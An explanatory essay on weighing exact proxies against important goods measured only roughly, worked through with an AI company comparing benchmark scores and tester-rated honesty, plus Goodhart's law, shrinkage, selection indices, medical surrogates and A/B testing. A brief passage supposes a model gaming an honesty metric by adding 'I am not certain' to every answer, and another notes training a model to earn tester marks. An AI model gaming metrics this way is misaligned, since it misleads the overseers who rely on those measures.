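# Choosing between precise measurable proxies and important goods that are hard to measure

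## The question, and the old maxim about precision and importance

When people compare options, the quality they can measure exactly is often less important than one they can only judge roughly. Education officials can count correct answers on a test more easily than they can measure what pupils have learned. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists other pairs: step counts and health, GDP and welfare, citation counts and good research.

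Companies that build AI systems meet the same difficulty. Suppose a company has trained two models and can release only one. On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, Model A solves 814 of 1,000 programming tasks and Model B solves 791. Scoring the same answers again gives the same counts. Five testers then spend a day questioning both models and rate each one's honesty out of ten. B averages 7.2 and A averages 6.0, but one tester rated A higher, and another five testers might have found a smaller gap or none. The company thinks honesty matters more than 23 programming tasks, but it is far more confident that A solved more tasks than it is that B is more honest.

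### Precision, validity and importance

Honesty in this case is the important good, written G: what the chooser cares about in the end and can judge only roughly. The benchmark score is the measured quantity, M, which anyone can establish exactly. M becomes a proxy when someone uses it in place of G. The testers' marks are readings of G. A reading is any available estimate of the important good, and it equals the good plus some error:

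reading = G + error

A reading is precise when its error varies little. The noise ratio, k, is the variance of the error divided by the true variance of the good among the options, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The reliability of a reading is the share of its variance that comes from true differences in the good, and it equals 1/(1 + k) when the errors are independent of the good. Suppose honesty truly varies among candidate models with a standard deviation of one point on the testers' scale, and a single tester's error also has a standard deviation of one point. Then k is 1, and half the variance in that tester's marks reflects honesty. Averaging the marks of five such testers, whose errors are independent of one another, cuts the error variance to a fifth, so k falls to 0.2 and reliability rises to about 0.83.

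Validity is how well a measure tracks what its users want it to track, which is separate from its precision. If the company tired of its testers' disagreements, it could instead count how often each model writes "I am not certain". A short program could do this without error. But a model could attach the phrase to every answer, true or false, and the count would then be precise but invalid, because it would carry no information about honesty. The testers' marks may scatter by a point or more in either direction and still centre on the right value, which would make them valid despite their imprecision.

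*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) covers both kinds of error. In its simplest model, a metric equals the goal plus random noise. It also mentions wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instruments can tolerate. Such a gauge could return the same wrong figure all afternoon. Taking more readings reduces scatter but doesn't correct the gauge's error, just as averaging several testers' scores doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If five testers all mistake a warm manner for candour, their average will be a fairly precise measure of warmth.

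Whether a figure is exact also depends on what it is used to measure. For example, 814 is an exact count of tasks solved, but as an estimate of how much Model A would help a working programmer it has some error, and readers can't tell from the count how large that error is.

The importance weight of a good is how much one standard deviation of it adds to total value, regardless of how accurately the good can be measured. If being one standard deviation more honest than usual adds three times as much value to a model as being one standard deviation better at programming, then honesty has three times the weight.

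### A sign of the good, or a lesser good

An exact measure, M, can relate to the important good, G, in two ways. We can tell them apart by asking whether a chooser who knew G perfectly would still want more of M.

A school that knew exactly what each pupil had learned would have little use for test marks, which are only a sign of learning. But a company that knew exactly how honest its models were would still want them to write working code, because programming skill is valuable in itself, though less important than honesty.

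The two cases invite different mistakes. When M is only a sign of G, the only problem is finding evidence of how closely M tracks G among the options at hand. M should get no weight of its own, and a rough reading of G can be used alongside it as a second estimate of the same thing. When M is a lesser good, better evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone with perfect knowledge of both models would still have to decide how much programming skill to give up for how much honesty.

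The company in the example faces that kind of trade-off, since a model's success at programming tasks reveals little about whether it tells the truth. If the company were using the benchmark to judge how good each model is overall, it would face a problem of evidence. Many measures track something valuable and also give evidence about other things. Programming skill, for example, is useful and is also some indication of general ability. Someone who doesn't separate the two can easily count the same points twice, once as skill and once as evidence of everything else.

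### Evidence, search and reward

How people use a measure matters as much as what it measures. When the company compares two finished models' scores on M, it is using M as evidence for one decision. Comparing the scores changes neither model, so it doesn't disrupt any general tendency for higher-scoring models to have been more useful in the past.

Now suppose the company produces ten thousand variants and keeps the top scorer, or trains a model step by step to raise its score. M is now the objective of a search. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so the winner is probably worse than its score suggests. A hard enough search may also reach unusual options where the old relation between M and G no longer holds.

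A measure can also serve as a reward for an agent, meaning a person or system that can act to raise it and gains by doing so. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people supposedly collected by breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also say "supposedly", but the story illustrates the mechanism whether or not it happened. Before the bounty, a dead cobra was decent evidence that there was one fewer cobra about. The bounty gave people a reason to breed cobras and kill them, which made a dead cobra weaker evidence.

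Manheim and Garrabrant draw nearly the same distinctions. They separate failures that need only selection on a metric, failures that arise when someone intervenes in the system, and failures that other agents cause. These categories match evidence, search and reward only loosely, because picking one of two finished models is already a very weak form of selection, and training alters a model as well as selecting among versions of it.

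Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, warned that an observed statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Some proxies can stay informative under pressure, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally distinguishes these from proxies that become useless or do harm.

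### The maxim from Aristotle to Tukey

There is a very old piece of advice for people in the company's position, which is to prefer a rough grasp of something great to an exact grasp of something small. Its materials are in Aristotle, though he did not lay it down as a rule. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, begins by saying that all knowledge deserves honour but that some kinds deserve more, either for their "greater exactness" or for the "higher dignity and greater wonderfulness" of their objects. The Greek word for exactness here is *akribeia*, which translators also render as precision or accuracy. Precision and importance thus appear as two separate grounds for valuing a study. Aristotle does not have to trade one against the other, because he thinks the study of the soul ranks high on both. (He does add, a few lines later, that assured knowledge about the soul is among the hardest things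 in the world to attain.)

In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle describes a case where the two grounds favor different subjects. He writes that the heavenly bodies are eternal and divine but give our senses little evidence, whereas anyone willing to take the trouble can learn a great deal about the plants and animals around us. Even so, he says, the little we grasp of the heavens pleases us more than all our knowledge of the world around us, just as we would rather catch a partial glimpse of someone we love than study other things at leisure.

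But Aristotle adds that knowledge of earthly things is more certain and complete, and that their nearness to us "balances somewhat the loftier interest" of the heavens. He is introducing a long work on animals and asking his readers not to disdain the humbler ones. He has already written about the heavens as far as conjecture allowed, and he doesn't say which study is better.

Aristotle's best-known remark about precision, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is that an educated person looks for it "just so far as the nature of the subject allows". He thinks it equally foolish to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician and to demand strict proofs from an orator. Ethics and politics allow only rough conclusions, he says, because good things do not always have good effects. Wealth has destroyed some people, and courage others. By this standard, a manager who will not discuss honesty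 until someone produces a figure asks for too much precision, and one who ignores an exact and relevant count in favour of a general impression asks for too little. Aristotle thinks the rough judgements worth hearing come from people who know the subject, have experience of life and do not simply follow their feelings. He also says the goal of the inquiry is action, not knowledge, which makes the passage more relevant to the company's problem than anything he wrote about the heavens.

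The maxim in its familiar form comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. In the *Summa Theologiae*, under the question *Whether sacred doctrine is nobler than other sciences?*, Aquinas considers the objection that a science's nobility depends on its certainty. People can doubt the articles of faith, so sciences with indubitable principles must be nobler than theology. Aquinas replies that we should want "the slenderest knowledge that may be obtained of the highest things" more than the surest knowledge of lesser ones. He cites Aristotle's work on animals for this but leaves out the consideration Aristotle weighed against it. Quoted alone, the reply also seems to concede more to uncertainty than it does. Aquinas holds that sacred doctrine is also more certain than the other sciences, because it rests on divine knowledge, which cannot err. He attributes our doubts to our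 own weakness and compares us to an owl dazzled by sunlight.

In his *Commentary on Aristotle's De Anima*, Aquinas explains why he puts a science's object before its certainty. He says we can value an activity for its object or for how well someone does it. Building is a better activity than bed-making because a building is a better thing than a bed, but when two people put up the same sort of building, we compare their workmanship. The object of a science is essential to it, while certainty is only a quality of it, so even "conjectural and probable" knowledge of exalted things surpasses great and certain knowledge of inferior ones. Taken strictly, this means that certainty matters only between sciences with equally good objects. Otherwise, the science with the better object ranks higher, however uncertain it is.

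Seven centuries later, the American statistician John Tukey (1962) gave a secular version of the maxim in *The Future of Data Analysis*. He wrote that an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague, is "far better" than an exact answer to the wrong one, which "can always be made precise". His reason was that data analysts only ever know approximately what their problem is, so an exact answer must be an answer to a simplified substitute. This reasoning doesn't rank subjects by nobility.

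Tukey was complaining about the habit of treating statistics as optimisation. He described how work on a new problem develops, from recognising the problem, through trying out techniques and comparing them roughly, to comparing them by a "precise (and thereby inadequate) criterion" and finally optimising by that criterion. He thought too many statisticians cared only about the late stages. Choosing the criterion takes judgement, which the exactness of the later work tends to hide. He also quoted George Kimball's warning that people keep improving on "best" solutions simply by pointing out a variable that nobody had suspected.

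Tukey accepted optimising but saw a danger in taking its results too seriously. Calculus students work out which shape encloses the most volume for a given surface area, and no one complains that milk bottles come in other shapes, because everyone understands that the exercise offers guidance. His "thereby" goes too far, however. If the post office charges by weight, a parcel's weight is a precise and fully adequate criterion for working out the postage.

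### What the maxim leaves open

Aquinas was ranking knowledge by its worth to the person who has it. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, in the chapter *That it is an advantage for things that cannot be searched out*, he says that any knowledge of the noblest objects, however imperfect, "confers a very high perfection on the soul". He may be right, but that does not settle what anyone should optimise, because a chooser gains from knowledge only if it can improve the choice. If the testers' marks were so erratic that no possible result should change which model the company released, they would be worth nothing to the decision, however much honesty matters, and the exact count of programming tasks could reasonably decide it. With better testers, the marks could easily outweigh the count. Which measure should prevail depends on the noise ratio and the importance weights, and neither can be worked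 out from words like "slenderest" and "highest".

Aquinas separated practical sciences from speculative ones and ranked the practical ones by the purposes they serve. He put politics above military science because the good of the army serves the good of the state. This ranking is closer to what the company needs, since it settles which aim should give way when a lesser aim conflicts with the one it serves. But it doesn't help a government that can count its soldiers exactly and has only a vague idea of how the state is doing.

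Anyone who applies the maxim must also already know which thing is higher. Aristotle was sure that the heavens were excellent beyond comparison with anything on earth, partly because he mistakenly believed that they had never come into being and would never perish. Stars in fact form and burn out. The company's belief that honesty outranks programming skill is better supported, but it is also a judgement, and a sensible company might hold it more strongly for a model that gives medical advice than for one that only rewrites code under automatic tests. Tukey's version has the same gap, because analysts who know their problem only approximately may also be wrong about which question is the right one.

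Slight knowledge of something important is valuable only if it is really knowledge, just as a glimpse of someone we love is no great pleasure if it turns out to have been a stranger. Aquinas sets a similar condition in *The Summa Against the Gentiles*, where he calls weak reasoning about the loftiest things useful "provided that there is no presumption" that it can fully grasp or prove them. Model B's lead of 1.2 marks favours B only to the extent that the marks track honesty. If the testers were responding to its pleasant manner, the company has learned nothing about which model is more honest, however important honesty is.

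## How much weight a noisy reading of the important good deserves

The company choosing between Models A and B values both honesty and programming skill but can measure only programming skill exactly. To weigh one against the other it needs a common scale. For each good, it can subtract the average among its candidate models and divide by the standard deviation, so that M and G both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If each good adds to a model's value in proportion to its importance weight, then

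value = w_M · M + w_G · G

The company knows M but has only a reading of G, and the error in that reading has a variance of k on this scale. Assume for now that M and G are independent, so a model's programming skill doesn't help predict its honesty, and that the testers' errors are independent of both.

### The rule for a lesser good

Readings of honesty vary more than honesty does. Their variance is 1 + k, and only 1 of that comes from real differences between models. A model whose reading is one point above average will therefore tend to be less than one point above average in honesty, and the best estimate of its honesty is the reading divided by 1 + k. (If the good and the errors both follow normal distributions, this is exactly the average honesty of models with that reading.) Putting the estimate in place of G gives

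score = w_M · M + w_G · reading / (1 + k)

The precisely measured proxy keeps its full weight. The reading of the important good loses weight as it gets noisier, but its weight never reaches zero, and if the good is important enough, that can make up for a great deal of noise.

Suppose benchmark scores among the company's candidates have a standard deviation of 20 tasks, so Model A's lead of 23 tasks is 1.15 standard deviations. Model B leads by 1.2 points on honesty. With five testers k is 0.2, so the best estimate of B's true lead is 1.2/(1 + 0.2), or 1 standard deviation. If honesty has three times the weight of programming skill, B's advantage is worth 3 and A's is worth 1.15, so the company should release B. B would still be the better choice if the same gap had come from a single tester, with a k of 1. A is the better choice only when k is above about 2.1.

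That calculation settles one choice. A company that has to decide in general whether to go by the count or by the testers needs to know how much each criterion gains on average. Suppose it keeps options whose score on some criterion averages one standard deviation above the mean, and call this one unit of selection. The expected gain in value is the covariance between value and the criterion, divided by the criterion's standard deviation. Selecting on M alone gains w_M. The reading has a covariance of w_G with value and a standard deviation of √(1 + k), so selecting on the reading alone gains w_G/√(1 + k). The reading is the better single criterion when

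w_G / w_M > √(1 + k)

Selecting on the combined score gains √(w_M² + w_G²/(1 + k)), which is always more than either criterion gains alone.

With w_M = 1, w_G = 3 and k = 8, the error has a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the good, and only a ninth of the variance in the readings comes from the good itself. Selecting on these ratings alone still gains 3/√9, or 1 unit of value per unit of selection, the same as selecting on the perfect count, though many managers would throw such ratings away. Using both gains √2, or about 1.41. Picking the best of ten candidates amounts to about 1.54 units of selection, so a company would gain about 1.54 from either criterion alone and 2.18 from both. If it could measure honesty perfectly, using both would gain 3.16 per unit of selection instead of 1.41, which is the reason to spend money on lowering k.

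People can also trust the reading too much. Someone who agrees that honesty matters three times as much, and so adds three times the raw reading to the programming score, gains only about 1.10. The noise in the ratings then outweighs the programming score, and the second criterion adds almost nothing.

### Where the rule comes from

Plant and animal breeders worked out the general version of this rule. A breeder cares about several inherited traits at once but can observe only the grown plant or animal, and soil, feed and luck affect some traits much more than others. According to *Linear selection indices in modern plant breeding*, Smith developed the method for plants in 1936 and Hazel for animals in 1943.

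Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, in *Multiple Trait Selection*, a chapter of a university textbook, derive it step by step. The breeder's true objective is a sum of the inherited values of the traits, each multiplied by its economic value. The index is a sum of the observed traits, each multiplied by a weight that the breeder has to find. Choosing the weights that make the index correlate as strongly as possible with the objective leads to

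b = P⁻¹Ca

where b is the list of weights, P is the table of variances and covariances of the observed traits, C is the same table for the inherited values, and a is the list of economic values. With one exact trait, one noisy trait and no correlation between them, this reduces to the rule above. The breeders' term for 1/(1 + k) is heritability. Beavis and colleagues add that Williams showed in 1962 that the same weights also give the largest expected gain and the best chance of picking the right candidate.

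*The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) says that to use this method a breeder must know each trait's relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability, as well as the observed and genetic correlations between every pair of traits. In practice breeders substitute estimates. Some avoid most of the estimating by using the economic values as weights, which Beavis and colleagues call a base index. This mistake cut the gain to 1.10 in the example, though it reduces the gain only slightly when all the traits are about equally heritable.

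The weights don't have to be very accurate. In the example, the ideal weight on the reading is a third of the weight on M. A company that used a sixth or two thirds would still gain 1.34 instead of 1.41. Only a large error, such as ignoring the noise or ignoring the reading, loses much of the benefit. So although nobody knows whether honesty is worth exactly three times as much as programming skill, that isn't a reason to leave honesty out.

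### Shrinkage and the optimizer's curse

Dividing the reading by 1 + k is an example of shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards what was expected beforehand, and moving it further the noisier it is. On the testers' own scale,

estimate = expected mark + (reading − expected mark) / (1 + k)

If candidate models average 6 for honesty and a single tester with a k of 1 gives a new model 9, the best estimate of its honesty is 7.5. Some models score 9 because they are unusually honest and others because they were lucky with their tester, and on average luck accounts for half of the three-point lead.

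People who neglect shrinkage make their worst errors about the options with the highest estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because, as Manheim and Garrabrant explained, selecting for a high estimate also selects for favourable error. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes figures for the extreme case in which all the options are equally good. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with thirty, by about two.

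The problem shrinks slowly as the real differences between options grow. For three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Their original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

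The exaggeration is very large when readings are very noisy. If the company picks the most honest-looking of thirty models with a k of 8, the winner's reading will average about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, but its true honesty will average only about 0.7. That is still better than average, but a company that took the reading literally would believe the model was extraordinarily honest, and might give up a lot of programming skill to get it.

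Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink all the estimates before choosing. When every option has the same noise and the same expected value, and only one good matters, this lowers the chooser's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some readings are noisier than others, it can change the choice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents printed on the lid. One estimate is 50, with hardly any error. The other nine could each be off by as much as 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so choosing the highest estimate yields about five fewer coins than choosing the precise one.

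Other commenters objected that it isn't obvious what to expect beforehand, and that a poor prior expectation may only hide the old mistakes. This is a fair worry about a single unusual option, but with a group of similar options, the chooser can work out much of what to expect from the readings themselves. The nine noisy numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The printing errors alone would produce a variance of about 67, so almost all the spread is error. Shrinking the 60 toward the average by the corresponding amount gives an estimate of 49.4. The box marked 50 is therefore the better choice, and the chooser can work this out without opening any of the boxes.

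### When the measure is only a sign of the good

So far M has been worth something in itself. Now suppose that the company cares only about how much a model helps working programmers, and that the benchmark matters only as a sign of this. The reading might be the opinion of a few programmers who have used the model for a week. If benchmark scores have a correlation of ρ with real helpfulness, selecting on them gains ρ standard deviations of helpfulness per unit of selection. Selecting on the programmers' opinion gains 1/√(1 + k). The opinion is the better guide when

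k < 1/ρ² − 1

If the exact benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 with real helpfulness, the opinions are the better guide until the variance of their error exceeds three times the variance in real helpfulness.

A sign with a correlation of 0.5 has the same break-even point as an independent lesser good with half the importance weight. The table gives the break-even point for both cases.

| Correlation of M with G, if M is only a sign | w_G/w_M, if M is an independent lesser good | Noise ratio k below which the reading alone wins | Error's standard deviation at that point, relative to the good's |
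|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 24 | 4.9 |

Here too the chooser does better using both M and the reading. The best estimate of G gives M a weight of ρk/(1 − ρ² + k) and the reading a weight of (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + k). With ρ at 0.5 and k at 3, these are 0.4 and 0.2, and the gain rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The improvement is smaller than for two separate goods because the benchmark and the opinions partly repeat the same information. As the reading gets more accurate, M's weight falls toward zero, because M matters here only as evidence about G. If M is also a lesser good in its own right, its total weight is w_M plus w_G times its weight as evidence.

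### Correlated levels and correlated effects

The rule for a sign depends entirely on the correlation ρ, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Someone choosing among finished options needs the correlation between levels, which is how strongly patients, pupils or models with more M also tend to have more G. Deciding whether to do something that will raise M requires the correlation between effects, which is how strongly actions that raise M also tend to raise G. A strong correlation between levels does not establish a correlation between effects.

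Doctors learned this through serious harm to patients. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these extra beats are a risk factor for later cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats also prevented sudden deaths. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

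The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final figures in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac causes killed 17 and 5, and non-cardiac causes killed 3 and 5.

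Counting more heartbeats wouldn't have revealed the danger. The extra beats were a valid sign of which patients were at risk, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also affected the heart in another way. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention one proposal that the drugs slowed the electrical signal, making it easier for an impulse to travel in a circle and set off the heart again. Nobody has established the mechanism.

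A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result of CAST to many heart conditions that the trial never covered. The correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the important good is specific to the treatments and patients studied, and may differ for a new treatment.

Medical researchers call a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about a surrogate endpoint. Bone density failed as a surrogate when fluoride made bones denser in people with osteoporosis, yet fractures increased, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how researchers now test surrogates at two levels. At the patient level, they check whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. At the trial level, they compare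 many randomised trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more.

Breast cancer treatment given before surgery leaves some patients with no detectable invasive cancer. An analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients found that these patients had less than half the rate of later relapse and other bad events seen in the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But differences in how often treatments cleared the cancer explained only 3% of the variation in the treatments' effects on later events (uncertainty range 0 to 25%).

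In the rule for a sign, 3% corresponds to a ρ² of 0.03. A noisy reading of patients' later outcomes would then be a better guide than the surrogate to which treatment works, even if its error variance were about 32 times the variance of the true effects. At 25%, the top of the uncertainty range, that limit falls to 3 times. Either way, a trial that measures later outcomes badly can easily be worth more than one that measures the surrogate perfectly.

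Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate that predicts individual patients' outcomes can fail to predict a treatment's effect across trials. The treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate. Patients with milder disease may do better on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever the treatment does. Doctors may also act on the surrogate, for instance by treating patients more aggressively when some cancer remains, so that patients given a weaker first treatment have the same survival as those given a stronger one.

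Some surrogates predict a treatment's effect on the important outcome well. Across 8 trials in women with one type of early breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. A surrogate can also become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival in an analysis of 10 older trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments, given after progression, weakened the link.

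The company faces both kinds of question. The past link between benchmark scores and helpfulness is relevant to choosing between A and B. But a new training step that raises the score may or may not make a model more helpful, depending on what else the step does.

### Learning the weights from past experiments

Estimating a correlation between effects takes many experiments that recorded both M and G, and large internet companies are among the few organisations that have them. These companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly show some users a changed version of a product and compare them with users who see the old one. They call the outcome they most want to improve the north star. It is often something like whether subscribers stay, which a small change to the product barely affects, so the estimated effect is mostly noise. They therefore also look at proxies that respond more clearly,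 such as clicks.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to combine the two. The experimenter takes a weighted average of the estimated effect on the proxy and the estimated effect on the north star, and launches the change if the average is significantly above zero. For reasonably large experiments, the weights that do most for the north star are very nearly

weights ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

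The symbols have these meanings:

- ∝ means "in proportion to"; the experimenter then scales the weights to add up to 1.
- Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the true effects across experiments, for the proxy and the north star.
- Ω is the same kind of table for the variation between individual users.
- n is the number of users in each arm of the experiment, so 2Ω/n describes the errors in the estimated effects. The 2 is there because an estimate compares two groups.
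- z is the number of standard errors by which the weighted average must exceed zero before a launch. It is about 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test.
- Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effects with the true effects on the north star.

If z is 0, meaning the experimenter launches every change with a positive average, this is the breeders' formula with all the economic value placed on the north star. A stricter threshold penalises noise more and shifts weight to the precise proxy, while a larger experiment reduces the errors and shifts weight back to the north star.

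Chou illustrates this with a simulation in which the true effects on the proxy and the north star have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, respectively, and a correlation of 0.8. The variances for individual users are 25 and 16, respectively, with a covariance of 8. Putting these values into the formula gives the weights in the table.

| Users per arm | Noise ratio k of the north star | Proxy / north star weights, original units | Proxy / north star weights, effects in standard deviations |
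|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 93% / 7% | 99% / 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 37% / 63% | 85% / 15% |
| 20,000 | 0.16 | 11% / 89% | 56% / 44% |

The last two columns describe the same decisions. They differ because a typical effect on the proxy is ten times as large, in its own units, as a typical effect on the north star, so the north star needs a larger weight to have the same influence. The 89% at 20,000 users depends on those units, just as the weight on height in a formula depends on whether height is in metres or centimetres. Reading it as the north star's share of influence over the decision would be badly misleading.

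The launch threshold has a large effect on whether the north star or the proxy is the better metric to use alone. Under Chou's formula for expected returns, an experimenter in this simulation who launched every change with a positive estimate would do better with the north star alone from about 5,550 users per arm. With the usual 5% significance test, the north star alone doesn't overtake the proxy until about 23,000 users per arm, because the test rejects many good changes whose estimates are noisy. An organisation that requires statistical significance before it acts therefore favours whatever it can measure precisely, even if it doesn't intend to.

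Chou also simulated changes that had no effect on the north star. Unless the two metrics were perfectly correlated, a proxy-only rule approved more of these changes as experiments grew, because more data made it easier to detect effects on the proxy, including those that did nothing for the north star. Under the blended rule, such mistakes became rarer with more users.

Chou then applied the method to 15 A/B tests at Netflix with 50 treatment arms. The north star was a later outcome, which Chou calls plays, and the proxy was an earlier one, clicks. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, judging by how far effects varied relative to their standard errors. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. The best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks at the typical size of 5 million users per arm, about 10% at 25 million, and all of it below about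 2 million. The same warning about units applies, and outsiders can't convert these percentages because Netflix keeps the scales confidential.

By Chou's estimates, the blend beat both single metrics across the whole range, and clicks alone beat plays alone even in the largest tests, so a good proxy can remain the better guide even with a lot of data. But these are expected returns calculated from the fitted model, not results from launching changes under each rule and comparing them. Plays are also a count. If Netflix ultimately wants viewers to be glad they subscribed, larger tests will measure plays more precisely but won't make plays a better measure of whether viewers are glad.

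The most precise metrics also tend to be less faithful ones. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. For each metric they calculated how often it showed a significant effect and how closely its effects agreed with later effects on the north star, which was the number of daily active users. The more sensitive metrics generally agreed less. At one extreme was the short-term value of the north star itself, which agreed best and was the least sensitive of all. Part of its agreement may come from shared noise, which the authors say is hard to separate from agreement between true effects. (Chou checked for this problem by splitting each experiment's users into two groups and comparing clicks in one with plays in the other.)

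Combining metrics can do better than relying on any one of them, which makes the trade-off less discouraging. Zito and colleagues built a weighted proxy and tried it on more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the north star moved significantly in the last week of a 30-day experiment, the proxy had detected a change 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in those experiments. Because the experiments lasted only 30 days, the results are little evidence about effects that take a year to appear. They also advise teams to try larger or better-designed experiments before building a proxy.

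### What the rules assume

All of these formulas need importance weights, which can't be estimated from data on M and G. Netflix can learn from experiments how clicks relate to plays, but not how much plays are worth compared with, say, viewers' sleep. Breeders can look up the price of milk, but the company has to judge how much honesty is worth. Its estimate can be wrong by a factor of two without much loss. It can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write down a number, because releasing the model with the higher benchmark score amounts to giving honesty a weight of zero.

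The formulas also treat the goods as comparable, so enough programming skill makes up for any loss of honesty. That may be reasonable for small differences between two fairly honest models. A minimum requirement makes more sense than a weight for goods that nobody should trade away, such as not helping to build a weapon.

Bias in the readings matters only if it favours some models over others. If every tester marks every model a point too low, the comparison is unaffected. But suppose the testers all mistake warmth for candour, and that differences in warmth add an error with the same variance as honesty itself. Then k for five testers rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and even with a thousand testers it would be about 1. Testers may also give higher marks for honesty to models that write impressive code. Their error is then correlated with M, and the simple score counts programming skill twice.

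The rules also assume that nobody is trying to raise the numbers. The company can estimate k and ρ from models whose developers had no reason to care about the testers' marks or this benchmark. If it then rewards its staff for those marks, or trains the next model to earn them, the estimates may no longer hold (Goodhart's law).

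## When rewarding the measurable draws effort away from the rest

So far the company has been choosing between models that already exist. Suppose it now pays its engineers a bonus for every extra programming task the next model solves. Some of the hours they spend on the benchmark would otherwise have gone into making the model honest, so the bonus changes which models the company will have to choose from.

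The rule for weighing two goods gives an exact measure of a lesser good its full weight, but it doesn't settle how large a bonus based on that measure should be. The measure may deserve much less weight, or none, as the basis for a reward.

### Two tasks and one reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens when an agent, whose reward is set by a principal, has several things to do. Its leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing ability.

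In the simplest version, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. A test measures the first with some random error, and nothing measures the second. The school pays a salary plus α₁ for each point on the test. The teacher dislikes risk, so the school has to make up for any luck in the test results with a higher salary. The best α₁ (equation 7 in their article) is

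α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the school.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder for the teacher as effort on it increases.
- C₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of effort on one task makes the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and energy.
- r is the teacher's dislike of risk.
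- σ₁² is the variance of the error in the test.

The numerator is the school's net gain when the teacher puts one more unit of effort into basic skills. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher works on it only until further effort becomes a burden. The extra effort on basic skills brings that point nearer, so the teacher reduces effort on higher-order thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂. The school gains B₁ from the extra effort and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the reduction. In the denominator, the part in parentheses is how much α₁ must rise to get one more unit of t₁. Multiplying it by rσ₁² gives the cost of the added risk.

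Suppose higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills, so B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, and let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. The table gives the best reward for a noisy test (rσ₁² = 0.5) and for a perfect one.

| C₁₂ | Best reward, noisy test | Best reward, perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (each task helps the other) | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
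| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

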